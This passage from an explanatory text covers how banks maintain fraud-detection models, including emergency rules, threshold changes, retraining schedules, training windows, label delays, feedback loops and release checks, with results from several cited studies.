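Some damage remains after a fault is fixed. If two days of payments never reached the system that counts them, each customer's seven-day total will be too low until those days drop out of the window, unless engineers recalculate it. The bank should rescore the payments it approved during the fault and pass the riskiest to investigators. Developers need to know the dates of the fault, or the faulty values will end up in the next model's training data.

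### Adding a rule, and removing it later

Investigators can write a rule against a new attack as soon as they understand it. For example, a rule might hold any transfer to an account that three unconnected customers have paid for the first time that morning. The main immediate risk is that the rule also stops many genuine payments. Tan and colleagues used a language model to write fraud rules at Coinbase. Before their test began, they decided that a rule had to match at least ten past frauds, that at least 30% of its matches had to be fraudulent, and that it could match no more than 2% of genuine payments. An investigator facing an attack that started an hour ago may have only three confirmed frauds, so an emergency rule has to be put into service on weaker evidence.

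Rules also accumulate. Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020) describe in *ARMS* how, as fraud changes, a rule that was once accurate can end up flagging only genuine payments. It still takes computing time and may send cases to investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators remove rules that raise too many false alarms, but a rule is hard to judge on its own. In the systems Aparício and colleagues studied, a payment can trigger several rules, and the one with the highest priority determines what happens to the payment. If staff switch off a rule that declines payments, a lower-priority rule may start accepting them. Some rules add a card or email address to a blocklist, and removing one of these also weakens every rule that uses the list.

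ARMS therefore tests whole sets of rules. It replays past payments with different rules switched off or given new priorities, and searches for a set that meets a goal the bank has chosen, such as keeping the same recall with fewer rules. It kept the original performance with about 50% of the rules at one Feedzai client and about 20% at another.

A replay can still misjudge a blocking rule, because the records may not show whether the payments the rule stopped were fraudulent. A rule that never fires may still be deterring criminals who have learned to avoid it. As a simple precaution, a bank can give every emergency rule an owner and an expiry date. Before the rule expires, the owner can check whether the current model would catch the frauds that the rule caught.

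### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more fraud only if the missed frauds score just below it. Suppose a model misses 600 frauds a month, averaging €500 each. Of these, 150 score just under the threshold, along with 6,000 genuine payments. At €10 per false alarm, stopping all 6,150 payments costs €60,000 and saves €75,000, so the change is worthwhile if investigators can handle the extra alerts. The other 450 frauds score near zero, among 900,000 genuine payments. Catching them too would cost a further €9 million in false alarms and save €225,000.

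A new threshold works best when there is more fraud but it looks the same as before. For example, if the odds of fraud have doubled for every payment, a bank that wants to stop payments with at least a 2% risk should lower its threshold from 2% to about 1%. If criminals have found a method that the model does not recognise, the bank needs a rule at first and then a model trained on examples of the new method.

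### When to retrain: the BGL BNP Paribas study

Retraining involves delays even when the computing takes only minutes. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues from the University of Luxembourg and the bank BGL BNP Paribas studied the effect of these delays, using 1,093,587 transactions that the bank handled over 5.6 years. The live model was too sensitive to use, so they followed the bank's instructions to build a random forest that accepts or refuses a client's transaction based on recent ones.

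Labels at the bank typically take 10 days to arrive, and quality checks and manual validation take another 28 days. A new model therefore enters service at least 38 days after the latest transaction it learned from. The bank's security policy also forbids models that learn continuously from live data without manual checks.

Simonetto and colleagues compared 16 ways of scheduling retraining. One was to retrain at fixed intervals. The other 15 used drift detectors, which start a retraining when the features, the model's errors or its uncertainty change. The researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect decisions) and counted how many retrainings each schedule used. The best choice depended on that number:

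| Retrainings over the test | Best schedule |
|---|---|
| Up to 7 | Fixed intervals |
| 7 to 22 | No clear winner |
| More than 22 | Detectors that monitor the model's errors |

The most successful detector was HDDM-W, which looks for a rise in the error rate and gives recent errors more weight. With 32 retrainings, it beat the best fixed schedule, which needed 136. Over the roughly three and a half years of the test, that is about nine retrainings a year instead of 38. With 38 a year and 28 days of checks for each, the bank would always have about three models awaiting release. Part of HDDM-W's advantage may come from hindsight. The researchers tried many settings for each detector and picked the best from their results over the test period, whereas a bank has to choose a setting in advance.

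Ignoring the two delays overstated by up to 39.86% how well the detectors limited the decline in performance. This percentage probably refers to the gain over never retraining, because the best scores were close, at 0.5909 without the delays and 0.5871 with them. According to the paper, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions on average, so this gap corresponds to roughly 1,100.

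The delays also changed which detector was best. Without them, the best was a version of the Page–Hinkley test, which also detects a rise in errors. Halving the 28-day deployment delay improved the results and doubling it made them worse. Only fixed intervals, HDDM-W and a detector that measures changes in the features had settings that stayed among the best in both cases. On a public dataset of electricity prices, with the same 38-day delay, no retraining schedule did better than keeping the original model.

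### Fixed dates or alarms?

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared fixed retraining intervals with two kinds of alarm in 3,933 simulations on artificial data, network attacks and loans. For models that stay unchanged between retrainings, fixed intervals beat both kinds of alarm when patterns changed suddenly or gradually, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the artificial data. Alarms did better only when the data switched back and forth between two patterns. These results don't necessarily contradict the Luxembourg study, because Dasari allowed at most 20 retrainings, and in that range Simonetto and colleagues also found fixed intervals at least as good. Dasari's alarms received every label immediately, which would have made them perform better than in a bank.

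The rarity of fraud also causes false alarms. Dasari tested ADWIN, a detector that compares the error rate in older and newer data, on the IEEE-CIS card payments. In 51 of 54 configurations, false alarms used up all the allowed retrainings before the date at which Dasari had split the data. By then, 190 of the 428 features had shifted significantly, but the model's performance showed no consistent decline. A bank that retrained whenever its features shifted would have gained little in this case.

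A fixed schedule can also produce fewer models than planned. In Dasari's simulations, retraining could not start until the previous model was in service. Under that rule, a bank that plans to retrain monthly but takes six weeks to release each model gets a new one only every two months.

For most banks, retraining on a fixed schedule seems the better default, with an extra retraining when confirmed labels show a serious decline in performance. Only a bank that can release many models a year has much to gain from an automatic detector.

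### How much history should the model learn from?

Recent payments show what criminals do now, but a short period may contain too few frauds. Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, tested this trade-off at the French banking group BPCE. Their models estimated whether a payee account that a customer had just added would receive fraudulent transfers within 30 days. The data covered about 6.5 million new payees from September 2021 to August 2022, of whom about 0.1% were fraudulent. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve over eight test months:

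| Method | Average area |
|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest, updated as each label arrives | 0.142 |
| XGBoost, retrained monthly on one month | 0.192 |
| XGBoost, trained once on three months | 0.199 |
| XGBoost, average of the last three monthly models | 0.207 |
| XGBoost, retrained monthly on three months | 0.234 |

Monthly retraining on a single month of data did slightly worse than never retraining. At BPCE's fraud rate, one month contains only about 500 frauds, so each new model lost more useful information from earlier data than it gained from the new month. Retraining on three months of data instead of one improved the result by 22%.

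Old frauds can also come back. In March, the model that was never retrained had the best result, at 0.338 compared with 0.320 for retraining on three months. By August it was well behind, at 0.226 against 0.289.

In every test month, a model updated with each new label did worse than XGBoost retrained on three months of data. One reason may be that BPCE identified most fraudulent accounts within days but waited 30 days to label the others genuine. Adding a drift detector to one simple tree model cut its average area from 0.088 to 0.020. Amekoe and colleagues suggest that the detector reacted mainly to the far more numerous genuine payees and discarded branches that recognised rare frauds.

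The right amount of history depends more on how many frauds it contains than on how many months it covers. The card data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used contain about 440 frauds a day, so 15 days provide about as many as BPCE saw in a year. At BGL BNP Paribas, the latest 400,000 transactions (about two years' worth) gave better results than the latest 50,000 or the entire history.

Retraining does not have to include a new search for the best settings, such as tree depth. In a test without delays, Simonetto and colleagues gained about 0.02 on the Matthews coefficient by tuning these settings carefully at the start. Tuning them again at each retraining added nothing at BGL BNP Paribas. The gain from the initial tuning was over four times the gain from retraining every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000.

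### Separate models for fast and slow labels

Retraining can use investigators' verdicts, which arrive quickly, and labels that arrive later but cover all payments. In experiments on more than 75 million European online card payments, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that training a separate model on each source and combining their scores worked better than putting both into one training set.

They assumed that investigators checked 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. Each day, they trained one random forest on 15 days of investigators' verdicts, *F*, and another on eight days of late labels, *D*. The fraud score was the average of the two:

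score(*x*) = ½ *F*(*x*) + ½ *D*(*x*)

They compared this with a single forest trained on the labels from the same 15 days. The table gives precision by payment and by card:

| Training labels | Payments, 2014–15 | Cards, 2014–15 | Payments, 2013–14 | Cards, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 50% | 21% |
| Both, in one model | 61% | 25% | 54% | 22% |
| Investigators' verdicts only | 73% | 32% | 73% | 32% |
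| Two models, averaged | 77% | 37% | 75% | 35% |

With 100 checks a day, the averaged models would have found about 37 fraudulent cards in 2014–15, compared with 25 for the single model.

The main reason, according to *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, is that investigators' verdicts are too small a share of a single training set to have much influence. The 2014–15 data contain about 185,000 payments a day, so eight days of late labels cover about 1.5 million payments, while a week of verdicts covers only 700 cards. Each tree learned from all the frauds but only a small random sample of the genuine payments, so it would have seen very few of the false alarms that investigators had cleared. These are the most useful examples for telling a suspicious but genuine payment from a fraud.

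Averaging also makes the alerts more selective. Only payments with average scores close to 1 get onto the day's list, so both models have to score a payment highly. Scores of 0.98 and 0.94 average 0.96, but scores of 0.98 and 0.40 average only 0.69. The model trained on verdicts is good at separating the riskiest payments, and the other model is good at recognising ordinary ones.

Recent verdicts also helped the system adapt. The researchers created ten artificial sudden changes by joining payments from non-consecutive months. After the change, card precision fell by 7.7% with the averaged models and by 12.5% with late labels alone. Frequent retraining may achieve little if the labels are old. In another test, where labels arrived after 15 days, a model never retrained had a card precision of 23% on the 2014–15 data. Daily retraining on late labels raised this only to 24%, while the averaged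 models reached 38%.

Giving the two models equal weight worked almost as well as choosing the best weight for each day in hindsight. Those weights averaged 0.52. But the experiments measured the accuracy of the alerts, not how many frauds the system missed. The simulated investigators also made no mistakes, unlike real ones.

### Redesign: features that follow recent fraud

If a model still misses a type of fraud after training on hundreds of labelled examples, its features probably lack the necessary information. A bank might then add data about receiving accounts or build a separate model for transfers. These changes take longest and carry the most risk of new faults, because engineers must build new data feeds and validators must review an unfamiliar design.

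One redesign reduces the need for later retraining by giving the model features that change with recent fraud. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, tested this on online purchases from two of Microsoft's business partners. Every day, their system recalculated fraud rates over the past four weeks and the past eight weeks for each product, email domain, billing country, and combination of device, currency and product code. If a product's four-week rate is 3% and its eight-week rate is 1%, criminals have probably begun to target it recently.

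The system also calculated each value's weight of evidence:

WoE = ln( share of frauds with the value / share of genuine payments with the value )

If a games console accounts for 10% of frauds and 2% of genuine purchases, its weight of evidence is ln 5, or about 1.6. If its share of frauds then falls to 1%, the weight becomes ln 0.5, or about −0.7. The model stays the same, but it can now give purchases of that console lower scores.

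At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the new features raised recall by a relative 2.23% at one partner and 12.3% at the other. At a fixed recall, they cut false positives by about 20% and 31%. Mao and colleagues split the purchases at random instead of by date, which is a poor way to test features meant to help with future fraud. The gain in service could therefore be larger or smaller.

The most recent fraud rates are too low because some fraud is reported late, although in the researchers' charts the live rates followed the same trend as the final ones. Blocking purchases could distort the rates more than late reports do. If the bank stops every fraudulent purchase of the console, no customer reports fraud on it, so its fraud rate falls and the model may start to approve such purchases again. To avoid this, the bank has to count investigators' verdicts on blocked purchases when it calculates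 the rate.

### Early signals as stand-in labels

A bank can also train on events that tend to precede a fraud report. For example, it might treat a payment as probable fraud if the customer locks the card within two days. These stand-in labels are available sooner than fraud reports but are often wrong. Suppose 2,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and customers lock their cards within two days of 60% of the fraudulent payments and 0.1% of the genuine ones. The bank would label 1,200 fraudulent payments and 998 genuine ones as probable fraud, so only about 55% of those labels would be correct.

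Sarig, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested early signals as stand-ins for true labels at Meta, where true labels can take weeks or months to arrive. Their method tries to balance the errors that early signals add against the risk of an out-of-date model if it trains only on true labels. On live traffic, it produced a statistically significant increase in revenue after losses. The models predicted nonpayment, which includes both reversed payments and customers who fail to pay, so the gain for fraud alone could differ. A bank would also have to find signals other than card locks for scams, because victims who still trust the scammer will not lock their cards.

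### When a model learns from its own alerts

Retraining can cause a model to miss some kinds of fraud permanently. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments of a certain kind each day, 4% of them fraudulent, and investigators check every payment that the model scores above 2%. They find the 40 daily frauds, and each retrained model estimates the risk correctly. Then criminals turn to other methods for a few months and the fraud rate falls to 1%. The next model scores these payments at 1%, so investigators stop checking them.

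When the criminals return, the true rate goes back to 4%, but customers report only ten of the 40 daily frauds. The bank records the other 30 as genuine, so every later model learns a risk of 1% and investigators never look again. Retraining more often would not help, because each new model learns from the same wrong labels.

Statistical corrections cannot easily solve this. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried importance weighting, which gives less weight to the kinds of payment that investigators were most likely to check. Those are also the likeliest frauds, and the precision of the model trained on verdicts fell from 73% to 68% on the 2014–15 data and to 59% on the earlier data. (The weighted test also used a different kind of random forest, which may explain part of the fall.)

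*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, the study of insurance claims, proves that an insurer can update its model as if it had chosen claims at random, provided that the choice depended only on past records. This helps to explain why the formula is not the main problem. Even the correct formula cannot replace evidence that nobody collected, and random checks outside the usual alerts are the most reliable way to collect it.

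### How much checking does a retrained model need?

If only the training data have changed, the bank does not need to repeat the full approval process, but it should run some quick checks:

- Compare the number of payments, frauds and missing values in the training data with the previous version's.
- Test the old and new models on recent labelled payments that neither has learned from.
- Compare recall for each type of fraud.
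- Run the new model in shadow for a day and compare how many payments exceed the threshold.

A new feature, label source or model type should have a full review, because these checks may not reveal a design fault.

How long a bank checks a retrained model before release should depend on the harm the checks prevent. Suppose a bank faces 2,000 frauds a month, averaging €500 each, and a retrained model would raise recall from 80% to 83%. Waiting 28 days to release it lets through about 56 extra frauds, costing €28,000. Suppose also that one retrained model in 20 has a fault that halves recall for a week before anyone notices. Each such fault would cost about €93,000, which averages €4,700 per release. A one-day check costs about €1,000 in extra fraud, so it saves money if it finds most of these faults, but a 28-day check costs more than it could save. A longer check would be justified if the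 likely fault were one that froze thousands of customers' accounts.

*ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a system for detecting fraud in cheques that businesses deposit after hours, proposes a middle course in which alarms would prompt retraining but staff would have to approve it. The process is not yet in use. An alarm would go off if the 30-day average area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 5%, or if a statistical test found a shift in an important feature. Retraining would use 12 months of labels and end with a test on separate data. At a large bank, many harmless changes would probably set off both alarms, but staff could dismiss them. The system would also record which version of the model produced each score, so that the bank could find and recheck payments scored by a faulty release.
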